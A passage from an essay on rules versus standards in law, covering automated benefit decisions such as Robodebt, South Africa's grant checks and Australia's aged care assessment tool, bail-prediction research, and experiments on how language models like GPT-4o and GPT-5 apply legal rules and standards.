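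Kaplow distinguishes when officials give the law its content from how detailed the law is. A rule can list fifty exceptions, and a judge applying a standard can consider only one fact. Comparing a crude rule with a careful judge therefore mixes differences in timing with differences in detail. Adding exceptions to a rule partly addresses the complaint that rules are over-inclusive, but only for exceptions that someone can foresee.

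Regulators may also not know how much compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* that under a standard, firms act first and the regulator can learn from their actions before setting the requirement. Large firms may then act strategically to influence that requirement, which they cannot do under a rule. If the police never enforce a rule such as a speed limit, drivers soon notice. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that people find it harder to tell when a state has stopped enforcing a standard, and may go on obeying it.

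### Cheap computation and personal directives

Software changes these costs, but not always in favour of rules. In the example without errors, reducing the cost of applying the rule from 10 per case to zero lowers the break-even point only from 1,837 cases to 1,800. If a language model could apply the standard for 50 per case instead of 500, while the rule still cost 10, the break-even point would rise to 22,500 cases, and many laws would be cheaper as standards.

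Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that advances in prediction and communication technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state only a general aim, such as safe roads without needless delay. Software would turn that aim into a precise directive for each situation, such as a maximum speed for a particular driver on a particular road in the rain, and show it to the driver before she acted. She would know exactly what to do, as under a rule, and the directive would fit her circumstances, as a good judge's decision under a standard would.

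To calculate that speed, however, somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one avoided injury. The legislature may never have decided this, and Hart's point about unsettled aims applies however much computing power is available. The proposal is most plausible for matters such as speed, where later crashes can show that the predictions were wrong, and much less plausible for evaluations, such as whether a tenant had a "good reason" to appeal late. Voters would also find personal directives hard to argue about, because it is much harder to campaign against a number that differs for every driver and changes with the weather than against a limit of 100 km/h.

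### Proving what a legal program does

A mistake in a program that applies law can affect thousands of people before anybody notices. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose catching such mistakes by mathematical proof. A language model would translate the law into a formal language, and a small separate program with no language model in it would check the translation. Their formal language extends Catala, a programming language that other researchers designed for statutes, which typically state a general rule and then add exceptions. A Catala program applies an exception if exactly one fits and the general rule if none does. It reports a conflict if two exceptions fit, and a gap if not even the general rule applies. If the park's rules had one exception that admitted ambulances and another that refused anything with a siren, Catala would report a conflict, whereas the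 simple program at the park gate always returned an answer.

The checker can also prove that something holds for every possible case. For example, it proves that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it if it can show that no set of dates would produce such a deadline. This method suits German deadlines well. One month after 31 January would be 31 February, so the civil code ends the period on the last day of February, and it moves the deadline to the next working day if that day is a Sunday. Heydari and Leowald add that Catala has already helped to reveal an error in the software that France's family benefits agency used.

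The guarantee is much weaker for words that need judgment. The checker can confirm that an argument covers every required step, but a language model still makes the judgment at each one. The list of steps may itself rest on a disputed reading of the law. In an example about the power of Congress over interstate commerce, the checker applies the rule that if an activity is not economic, the statute fails regardless of the remaining factors. Yet in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the code might contain the wrong rule and that they have not benchmarked their design against other systems. They cite a test in which a language model translated French tax law into Catala with 88.8% success, but that figure counts code as successful if its syntax is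 valid, even though such code may misstate the law.

Heydari and Leowald also expect precedent to shrink the area that needs judgment. If a court has banned mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, even though people ride them for fun, a later court has to ban motor scooters for the same reason. This works when courts have already weighed the relevant reasons. An ambulance introduces a new reason, and they accept that the earlier decisions then leave the court free to decide either way. New inventions and emergencies will keep raising such reasons, so the area may shrink but never disappear.

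### How much human decisions vary

Another part of the case for algorithms concerns what people do with discretion. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate noise from bias, which is an average error in one direction, and trace noise to several sources. Some judges are harsher than others overall. Two equally harsh judges may also be harsh toward different defendants, and one judge may decide the same case differently on another day. A standard formula in statistics combines the two kinds of error:

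mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a group of identical offences is 24 months, and half the judges give 12 months while the other half give 36. The average sentence is right, so the bias is zero, but the noise is 12 months and the mean squared error is 144. A formula that gives everybody 30 months has a bias of 6 months and no noise, so its mean squared error is 36. The formula does better by this measure, although it is wrong every time. The calculation assumes that someone knows the right sentence, and that a month too many in prison is no worse than a month too few.

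Asylum decisions in the United States are a well-known example of such variation. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another judge in the same court granted it to 88%. People from one country can have very different claims, but chance is unlikely to have given one judge almost all the strong ones.

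In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and requiring cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a decision tree, a sequence of at most five questions about recorded facts such as age and earlier warrants, that reproduced the decisions. For 17 of the 21, they found a tree that matched at least 85% of that magistrate's decisions.

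That figure overstates how simple the magistrates' decisions were. Before fitting the trees, the team removed about 18% of the cases because none of its good models could predict them. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining cases matches only about 70% of the total. The team read 100 of the removed cases and attributed all of them to noise in the data. Some were errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. In others, the magistrate had relied on facts that the database lacked. One defendant got a personal bond after saying he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two defendants faced similar charges of family assault, but only one got a personal bond, because the violence in the other case was worse. Supporters of discretion value individual judgments like these last two, and the team discarded them before testing whether magistrates follow simple rules.

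The results on consistency are harder for supporters of discretion to dismiss. In cases with similar recorded facts, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Facts missing from the database probably do not explain the gap, because they could affect similar-looking cases whether one magistrate or two decided them. The models for two of the magistrates gave different results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the variables that best predicted the decision. That does not by itself prove discrimination, but nobody could see the pattern by reading one decision at a time. The study did not examine who later missed court or committed another offence, so it cannot show which magistrate's approach was best.

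### Predicting who will miss court

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which predates today's language models, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tried to compare the results of judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm. They trained a model on bail cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail.

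Jailed defendants again had no chance to miss court, and judges may have jailed some of them for reasons missing from the data, such as a defendant saying in court that he was leaving the state. The team dealt with part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who received similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten with the highest risk scores and count how many of the other 80 missed court, since all of them were actually released. If fewer of them missed court than among the strict judge's 80, the model chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

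This comparison cannot show what would happen if the model released a defendant whom even the lenient judge had jailed. For its main results, the team had to assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. Manchanda and colleagues report simulated gains of up to 24.7% less crime with no increase in jailing, or up to 41.9% less jailing with no increase in crime, along with smaller racial disparities. "Crime" is a loose term here because the model predicted missed court dates. Both figures also depend on every judge in the city following the model.

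Later research supports the basic finding but makes more modest claims. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan re-examined New York's bail decisions under weaker assumptions and concluded that some judges, though not necessarily all, made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Manchanda and colleagues also cite work by Jongbin Jung and others (2020), who found that a formula simple enough for a judge to work out mentally could reduce unnecessary detention without causing more people to miss court.

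A judge may, however, have aims that the model does not include. She might release a man even though he is fairly likely to miss court, because in jail he would lose his job or have to leave his children alone. This objection has less force in New York than elsewhere, because state law required judges to base bail on the risk of flight. It has much more force where judges must by law decide what is fair, since a model can predict whether the man will miss a hearing but cannot determine how much weight his children's welfare should get.

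### Comparing software with real officials

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), object to comparing software with an ideal official. They regard human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, limited by memory and attention and, in government, often carried out by groups. An agency should therefore ask whether software would do a particular task better than the people who do it now. A tenant loses less, for example, when software replaces a tired official who would only have glanced at her letter.

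One advantage of software is that researchers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a judge. They can run 20,000 invented cases through a formula overnight, both as written and with the defendant's race changed, but they cannot ask a judge to decide that many. Manchanda and colleagues also think that a biased formula is easier to correct than a biased judge. They recommend only formulas that are open to inspection and do not propose replacing judges, partly because somebody has to step in when the data about a defendant are wrong.

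A comparison of accuracy can still hide how errors are distributed among people. Careless officials make different mistakes, so a tenant wronged by one may do better with another, but one faulty line of code affects everyone whose case meets its condition. Coglianese and Lai's demand for realism also applies to software, so a fair test would use the program the agency can afford and the records its clerks actually keep, including forms with contradictory answers.

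## Benefit systems that applied fixed rules to facts they left out

Welfare and care agencies decide millions of cases a year from recorded facts, and several have used fixed formulas for much of that work. Critics of automated law would expect absurd outcomes there, and large numbers have occurred in Australia and South Africa. Their causes are harder to establish. Hart's argument about foresight predicts trouble in cases with features that nobody imagined, but it does little to explain failures where designers went ahead despite a problem they already knew about.

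### Robodebt and the averaged year

Under Australian law, an unemployed person's benefit depends on how much she earned in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to search for people who had earned more than they declared. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared their fortnightly declarations with the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. If the tax figure was higher and the person did not explain the difference, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated how much benefit she had to repay.

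Take a woman who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the next 13, when she claims benefit. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rates were different.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
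|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | A$50 | A$50 |

She received A$6,500 while she was out of work, and the law entitled her to all of it. On the averaged figures, she was entitled to only A$650 for that period, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,850. The same figures would give her A$50 for each fortnight she worked, but the software does not credit her with that money because she made no claim for those fortnights.

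A second woman with the same annual income might have claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was working and hidden her wages. She would really owe A$6,500, but the averaging method would give her a debt of A$5,850, the same as the honest woman's, because it ignores when each of them earned the money.

Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount all year. But many people claim unemployment benefit because a job has just ended or because they get only irregular shifts, so the method was least accurate for the people the government applied it to. Claimants could correct the figures by producing payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier. That was difficult for anyone whose former employer had closed, and people had to disprove debts that the government had not established.

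The government conceded this in November 2019, when it agreed to Federal Court orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The orders declared that her averaged income could not show that she owed anything. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement said the government had unlawfully asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Repairing the damage was slow. A report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, drew on complaints about missing records, delayed reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy, according to extracts on the law blog barnoldlaw (2021).

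The law behind Robodebt required a figure for what a person earned in each fortnight, which a clerk could have read from a payslip without exercising judgment. The scheme's failure therefore does not show that machines cannot exercise judgment, though people often cite it as proof. The royal commission found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income did not fit the legislation.

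Automation mattered mainly because of scale. Compliance officers had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and by late 2016 the new system was starting about that many investigations every week. It made the same mistake 433,000 times, which officers working by hand could not have done. Some officers had also made the mistake when they averaged people's income themselves, but an officer handling one file at a time might have telephoned the employer first.

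### A discretion that nobody coded

Australia also requires most unemployed people to attend appointments and look for work. The software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework records whether they do, and the penalties for those who don't can include cancellation of their payment. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion not to cancel the payment in some cases, after considering the jobseeker's circumstances, such as an illness or a risk of homelessness.

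Nobody built that decision into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically after the law changed. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports a total of 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, thought they had probably had a "catastrophic impact" on vulnerable people. Green Left is a campaigning newspaper, but the government did not dispute the central finding. In the *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted every recommendation.

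The 964 cancellations were unlawful because no official had considered whether to make them. An official might still have cancelled most of the payments. Some people may have found work and no longer needed the money, and others may have had no information that would have changed the decision. Nobody asked them at the time, so there is no reliable way to count how many would have kept their payments.

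Hildebrandt's warning that code freezes the law fits this case closely, although the program did not reflect an amendment, rather than a slow change in the meaning of a word. Officials can miss amendments too, but an official who has to sign each cancellation might notice that the statute no longer requires it, and a jobseeker at the counter can point it out. Responsibility was also divided here. When Anderson published a second report in December 2025, DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) noted that the department shared some of the work of fixing the system with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

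The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) uses a single complaint, from a man Anderson called Mr D, to argue that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. This is a modest demand, and the two Australian schemes suggest why he thought it worth a report. A payslip was enough to expose the error in one, and anyone who compared the program with the statute could have found the error in the other.

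### Funeral money as income in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant during the pandemic for adults with little or no income, and now pays R370 a month. The constitution guarantees social assistance to people who cannot support themselves. The regulations implement this by limiting the grant to people whose income and financial support are within R624 a month. Every month, the South African Social Security Agency checks applicants by computer against government databases and the money going into their bank accounts.

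A man without work might receive R1,500 from relatives towards his mother's funeral and pass it to the undertaker the next day. The bank check would find a deposit of more than R624 and the agency would refuse his grant for that month, although he would be no better off than before, and probably worse off. The computer would have the amount and date of the deposit, but not what the money was for. The same could happen to somebody who borrowed money for medicine or looked after a neighbour's savings for a week.

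An appeal would not have helped him much, because the regulations did not let applicants submit new evidence. He could not have sent in the undertaker's receipt, and whoever heard the appeal would have had only the kind of records that had led to the refusal.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules, arguing that they shut out millions of people who qualified. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed. He held that the definitions of income and financial support were too wide, and ruled against the bank checks, the ban on new evidence and the requirement to apply online. The government appealed. The appeal court heard the case on 25 August 2026 and will decide whether the wider definitions stand.

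The agency has to deal with millions of people every month over a grant of R370, and it cannot pay officials to read everybody's bank statements. Even without full interviews, it could count only deposits that arrive from the same source several months in a row, which a computer can check just as easily, and let people explain the rest on appeal. A man whose brother sends him money for food every month would still be a difficult case. Better bank data would not settle whether regular help from a poor relative counts as "income", because that depends partly on what the grant is for.

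### How Australia's aged care tool sets a funding level

The results of Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool are more open to dispute, because no record shows how much help an old person needs. Since 1 November 2025 the tool has determined how much public money people receive under Support at Home, which pays for care so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It also affects how long they wait for the money.

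An assessor visits or telephones the person and asks a structured set of questions about their physical, cognitive and social needs. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, these questions combine 11 assessment instruments, each validated on its own. One algorithm uses the answers to place the person in a funding classification, and another sets their priority. The classifications run from level 1, worth A$10,731 a year, to level 8, worth A$78,106. A mistake of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

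*Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office, describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning that its designers chose its conditions rather than having a computer learn them. According to the Hindustan Times article, the weights came from experts, who estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. Ideally, researchers would have assessed a large number of people, recorded the care they turned out to need and checked whether that care kept them well, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The formula therefore reproduces expert opinion, which differs from one expert to another.

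The article adds that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound. If each instrument were wrong for 5% of people (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, 43% of people would have at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). The real effect could be much smaller, because a wrong result on one instrument may not change a person's level, and two errors may cancel out. But validating each instrument separately does not validate the formula that combines them.

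The tool could have been tested better than software that imitates judges, because later events could show, at least in part, whether the funding was right. Researchers could follow people at each funding level and count falls, hospital admissions and moves into nursing homes. They could not tell from those counts how many falls are worth preventing at A$20,000 a year, but they could find out whether people with dementia, for example, do worse than others at the same level.

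### How assessors lost the override

Under the programme's rules, an assessor who thinks the result is clinically wrong cannot replace it. Lauren Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance from the health department promised assessors an override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, it later emerged at a Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the programme began.

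Assessors seem to have learned of the decision much later. The news site HelloCare (2026) reports that the power vanished when the programme started, without consultation or announcement. Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, show that officials circulated "dot points on override", marked as highly important, on 14 October 2025, 18 days before the tool's results became binding.

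Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told reporters she felt "fury" at what had become of it. Her objection deserves extra weight because she had wanted the tool to exist. A questionnaire designed to inform a clinician can leave out rare conditions, since the clinician will add them. Once the result is binding, the decision leaves out those conditions too, even if the questions stay the same.

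Liao writes that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease. The disease destroys the nerves that control movement, and somebody who can still walk in March may be unable to swallow by September. An assessment of what she can do in March will understate what she needs by the time her funding arrives. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the Ombudsman's report includes a complaint from a family who faced a wait of ten to eleven months, though their mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs.

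On 3 June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which will help many of them. Agencies usually repair a fixed rule this way, by adding an exception for the cases that caused a scandal. Politicians recognise the name of motor neurone disease, and it has an organised charity, MND Australia, whose public appeals include *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). Someone declining just as fast from a rarer disease, or from three common ones at once, still depends on the ordinary formula.

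### The case for consistency

The government says it made the result binding so that people with the same needs would get the same support wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The department has also pointed out that funding is limited. These are good reasons. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help they had been approved for, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor who raises one person's priority may lengthen someone else's wait. If some assessors do this readily and others never do, how long people wait will depend partly on who assessed them.

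The formula removes this variation only after the assessor has entered the answers. When a woman says that she can shower by herself but is afraid of falling, one assessor may record that she manages alone and another that she needs help. The algorithm will consistently give those two answers different results. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson also found the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, so the quality of the answers probably varies a good deal.

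According to the Hindustan Times article, the algorithm may consistently allot less than experts would, particularly to people with cognitive problems or complex needs. Removing the override would make such a bias harder to see, because the department would no longer have a record of when trained people disagreed with the formula.

In mid-2026 the government added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Liao describes the result as a compromise in which assessors can change what goes into the system, while the algorithm still determines the funding. This could work well when an assessor has made a mistake. But when her answers were accurate and the funding is still wrong, she has a reason to change them until the algorithm produces the right level. She would then be exercising her discretion by entering false data about a patient. Letting assessors openly override the algorithm, with written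 reasons, would be more honest and much easier to audit.

### What the reviews show

People can ask the department to review a result. Liao counts 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. Allowing for the shorter period, that is roughly ten times the earlier rate. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

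| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed the result in 132 (59%) of the 224 cases where they either affirmed or changed it. People seldom ask for a review when they are satisfied with the result, so this percentage is not the tool's error rate. The department has cited more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, assessors would have completed about 117,000 between November and early June, and the 132 changed results would be about 0.1% of those. That percentage is also misleading because it counts everyone who did not request a review as correctly assessed, including people who were too ill to write a letter, did not know they could request one, or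 had no idea how the tool had reached its result.

The 215 withdrawals may include people who accepted an explanation, obtained a new assessment, gave up or died. Requests may have risen partly because the programme was new and newspapers were writing about it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of wrong results. The group's members earn more when clients get more funding, although that does not make the examples false. The figures show that the tool gets some cases wrong and that review corrects some of them, but not whether the tool does better or worse than assessors would.

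### The Ombudsman and the Senate

Anderson published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and, in a passage quoted by Orange City Life, that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This was more serious than criticism of individual cases because consistency was the government's main argument for the tool. Anderson also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

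Anderson complained in part that outsiders could not find out how the classification algorithm turned answers into results. The royal commission on Robodebt had recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that the rules and algorithms be public. It had also recommended a body to audit such systems. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Anderson found the department had complied with neither recommendation. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report, but he was not yet sure that independent experts could use it to reproduce anybody's result.

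The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the 200,000 later assessments, which had informed changes to the algorithm. But senators heard that nobody had trialled the algorithm before it went live, Liao reports. Anderson's account largely reconciles these claims. The trials and consultations had taken place, but they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing a questionnaire that advises assessors reveals little about how well it works once they can no longer override it.

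Anderson's investigation raised serious questions about the tool's results, but it did not test whether they were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. MND Australia had warned in April that an inquiry into complaints might miss the algorithm itself, and it was right on this point. Some press reports nevertheless present Anderson's findings as proof that many of the results were wrong. His findings on secrecy, quality control and legal power are much better supported than any claim about accuracy.

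He recommended changing the law to let the officials who make these decisions substitute their own decision for a result that was clinically inappropriate or against an older person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its escalation pathway. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. Someone will have to judge which circumstances are exceptional, so the route will bring human judgment back into the system, but only after the decision and only for people who ask.

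The Senate had already passed a stronger bill on 2 July 2026, according to the Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill, sponsored by the conservative Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, would restore the override by letting qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated somebody's needs or priority. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. To become law, it also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority.

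In November a Senate committee was still asking for the law to change. Its interim report on Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including one to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessment. HeadTopics reports that senators blamed the algorithms for frequently underestimating need, and that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for funding. The number of deaths is weak evidence about the algorithms, because very old people die at a high rate whatever their classification, and the wait also depends on how many packages the government funds and how many workers providers can hire. Linking the deaths to the algorithms would require evidence that those people were given too low a priority.

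The bill does not resolve the problem that, if assessors override the tool mainly upwards and the budget stays the same, other people will receive less or wait longer. Parliament could accept that or spend more, but a clinician assessing someone at home is not in a position to make that choice. The better argument for an override is that it would correct particular mistakes. This depends on assessors using it in the right cases, and researchers have tested whether officials who work with other tools do so.

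### Four kinds of failure

These programmes went wrong in different ways, and people who cite them together as evidence against automation tend to blur the causes.

| | Wrong data | Known bad proxy | Removed discretion | Unforeseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | in some cases | yes, averaged income | partly, as officers checked fewer files | no |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | not the main problem | no | yes, against the law | not shown |
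| Social Relief of Distress grant | yes, when databases were out of date | yes, bank deposits | yes, no new evidence on appeal | not shown |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | probably, from uneven assessments | untested | yes, by design | possible, not shown |

People relying on wrong data would make the same mistakes as a program. If a South African database still lists a woman in a job she lost last year, a clerk who trusts it will also refuse her benefits. The remedy is to correct the record and let her submit her dismissal letter.

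Both systems used poor proxies because the relevant facts were harder to get. One used averaged income in place of fortnightly income, and the other used bank deposits to judge whether people had the means to live. The designers could have predicted who would suffer in both cases, and in Australia lawyers did warn them. Clerks applying the same proxies by hand would have wronged the same people, though more slowly. The failures are therefore evidence of unlawful or careless design, but they do not show that software cannot apply law. A program that used real payslips would have calculated the benefit correctly.

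The older argument for human judgment gets its best support from cases where discretion was removed. The Australian legislature had decided that some cancellations required a decision about the individual, but nobody made one. The assessor who sees that a patient is deteriorating quickly has the relevant fact, and sometimes the training to interpret it, but no power to act on it. These examples show that a program can keep producing a result that the people closest to the case recognise as wrong, and that the agency may take months or years to change it. They do not show that officials always use discretion well.

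None of the four programmes offers a clear example of a fact that nobody could have foreseen. Relatives have always collected money for funerals, and doctors have known for well over a century how motor neurone disease progresses. But these examples don't show that better drafting would have prevented nearly all of the harm from fixed rules, because courts, journalists and ombudsmen notice errors that repeat. An unforeseeable case may happen only once, to someone whose form has no space for it, and leave only a refusal that looks like every other, so studying scandals is unlikely to reveal it.

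Hart's other reason, that lawmakers have not decided what they want in every case, is easier to find in these programmes. Ministers who promised care according to need had apparently not decided how to compare a woman who has been severely disabled for years with a man who can still dress himself but will be paralysed by winter. Drafters who limited a grant to people without income had not worked out whether a family's funeral collection counted as income. In both programmes, someone still settled the question in a formula or a definition, and applicants learned the answer when they did not receive the money.

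Without waiting for Parliament, the department could measure how often human judgment would lead to a different result, at least for the aged care tool. Assessors could record the level and priority they would choose before they see the algorithm's answer. Independent clinicians could then review a random sample of the disagreements, including cases where the person never complained, without knowing which answer came from the tool.

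## How language models apply rules and standards

The benefit systems in Australia and South Africa could process a fact only if somebody had made a field for it. A language model can take account of a letter explaining that a deposit was for a funeral, but it may not give the letter the weight it deserves. Since 2025 several teams have tested this by giving models cases and questions that people had also answered. The teams mostly measure whether the models' answers agree with settled law or with what people think, because nobody has a separate record of the right answers.

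### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and reported in *Judge AI* (2025) that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not. Law students who decided the same case had behaved much like GPT-4o.

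Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, as they describe in a summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). In one version they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means deciding by the legal text and precedent alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

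The summary, which the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, also suggests that formalism is embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The experiment cannot support that claim because it used only one model and one case, and developers can change how a model answers through further training without changing its architecture.

In passages quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran argue that human judges are better than GPT-4o because they can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o must be the worse judge, since it decided like a student. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* gives a more flattering account, saying that they found GPT-4o to be a competent judge.

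That argument assumes that people only improve between law school and the bench. Judges have seen more rules produce bad outcomes than students have, but they may also have grown less careful with precedent. Each version of the case also had only about eight judges.

A bigger problem is that sympathy is a poor substitute for equity. The surgeon in Bologna had an excellent reason to escape punishment, because he was treating a sick man. Sympathy for a war criminal might justify a shorter sentence, but it is not a comparable reason to overturn his conviction. Since GPT-4o ignored only sympathy, which arguably should not have counted, the experiment did not show how it would treat a fact that is relevant to the decision.

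### Which state's law applies

A second experiment by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), directly compares a rule with a standard. It reuses a case that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had given to 61 federal judges. In the case, as Lawtee explains in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver giving a friend a lift has an accident that injures the friend. The accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, but the court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim.

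Some American states answer such questions with a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the people and events. Suppose two friends who live in Kansas crash just across the border in Nebraska. The rule selects Nebraska law, but a judge applying the standard might well choose Kansas law because both friends live there.

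GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases under both the rule and the standard, while the judges followed it in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but some other models did not. Choosing between the two states at random would produce about 50%, so the judges' decisions seem to have depended very little on the law. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the judges' outcomes as inconsistent, with occasional factual or legal errors.

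*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a standard may be using discretion that the standard gives her. This might excuse some of the judges who had to apply the standard, but not those who had to apply the rule, which depended only on where the accident happened. The judges followed the rule more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 30 judges in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

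Federal judges also have law clerks who research technical points like this one, so a judge's score may understate how well her court would do. GPT-5's legal accuracy on the test is still impressive, and the judges' poor scores are not a reason to dismiss it.

The result is much weaker evidence about open texture, because researchers can mark an answer wrong only if the law already settles the case. Standards have plain cases too, as Hart observed about the "fair rate", and GPT-5 evidently handled this one. If the standard had left the case open, there would have been no correct answer to count, and the scores of 100% and 52% would mean little.

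### New shoes and guide dogs

The closest test of absurd outcomes uses everyday rules. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses short stories that state a rule, its purpose and what somebody did. In one, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots clearly breaks the rule, and a barefoot visitor with clean feet clearly follows it. A third visitor wears brand-new shoes, which break the rule's text but don't dirty the floor, and a fourth is barefoot with filthy feet. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the visitor broke the rule.

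The first of five experiments used four such rules, including bans on dogs in a restaurant and vehicles in a park. It compared the answers of 115 people with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, each run 240 times. A rule's text and its purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by all four models. The models' ratings fell even without the kind of exception that the program at the park gate would have needed for clean shoes.

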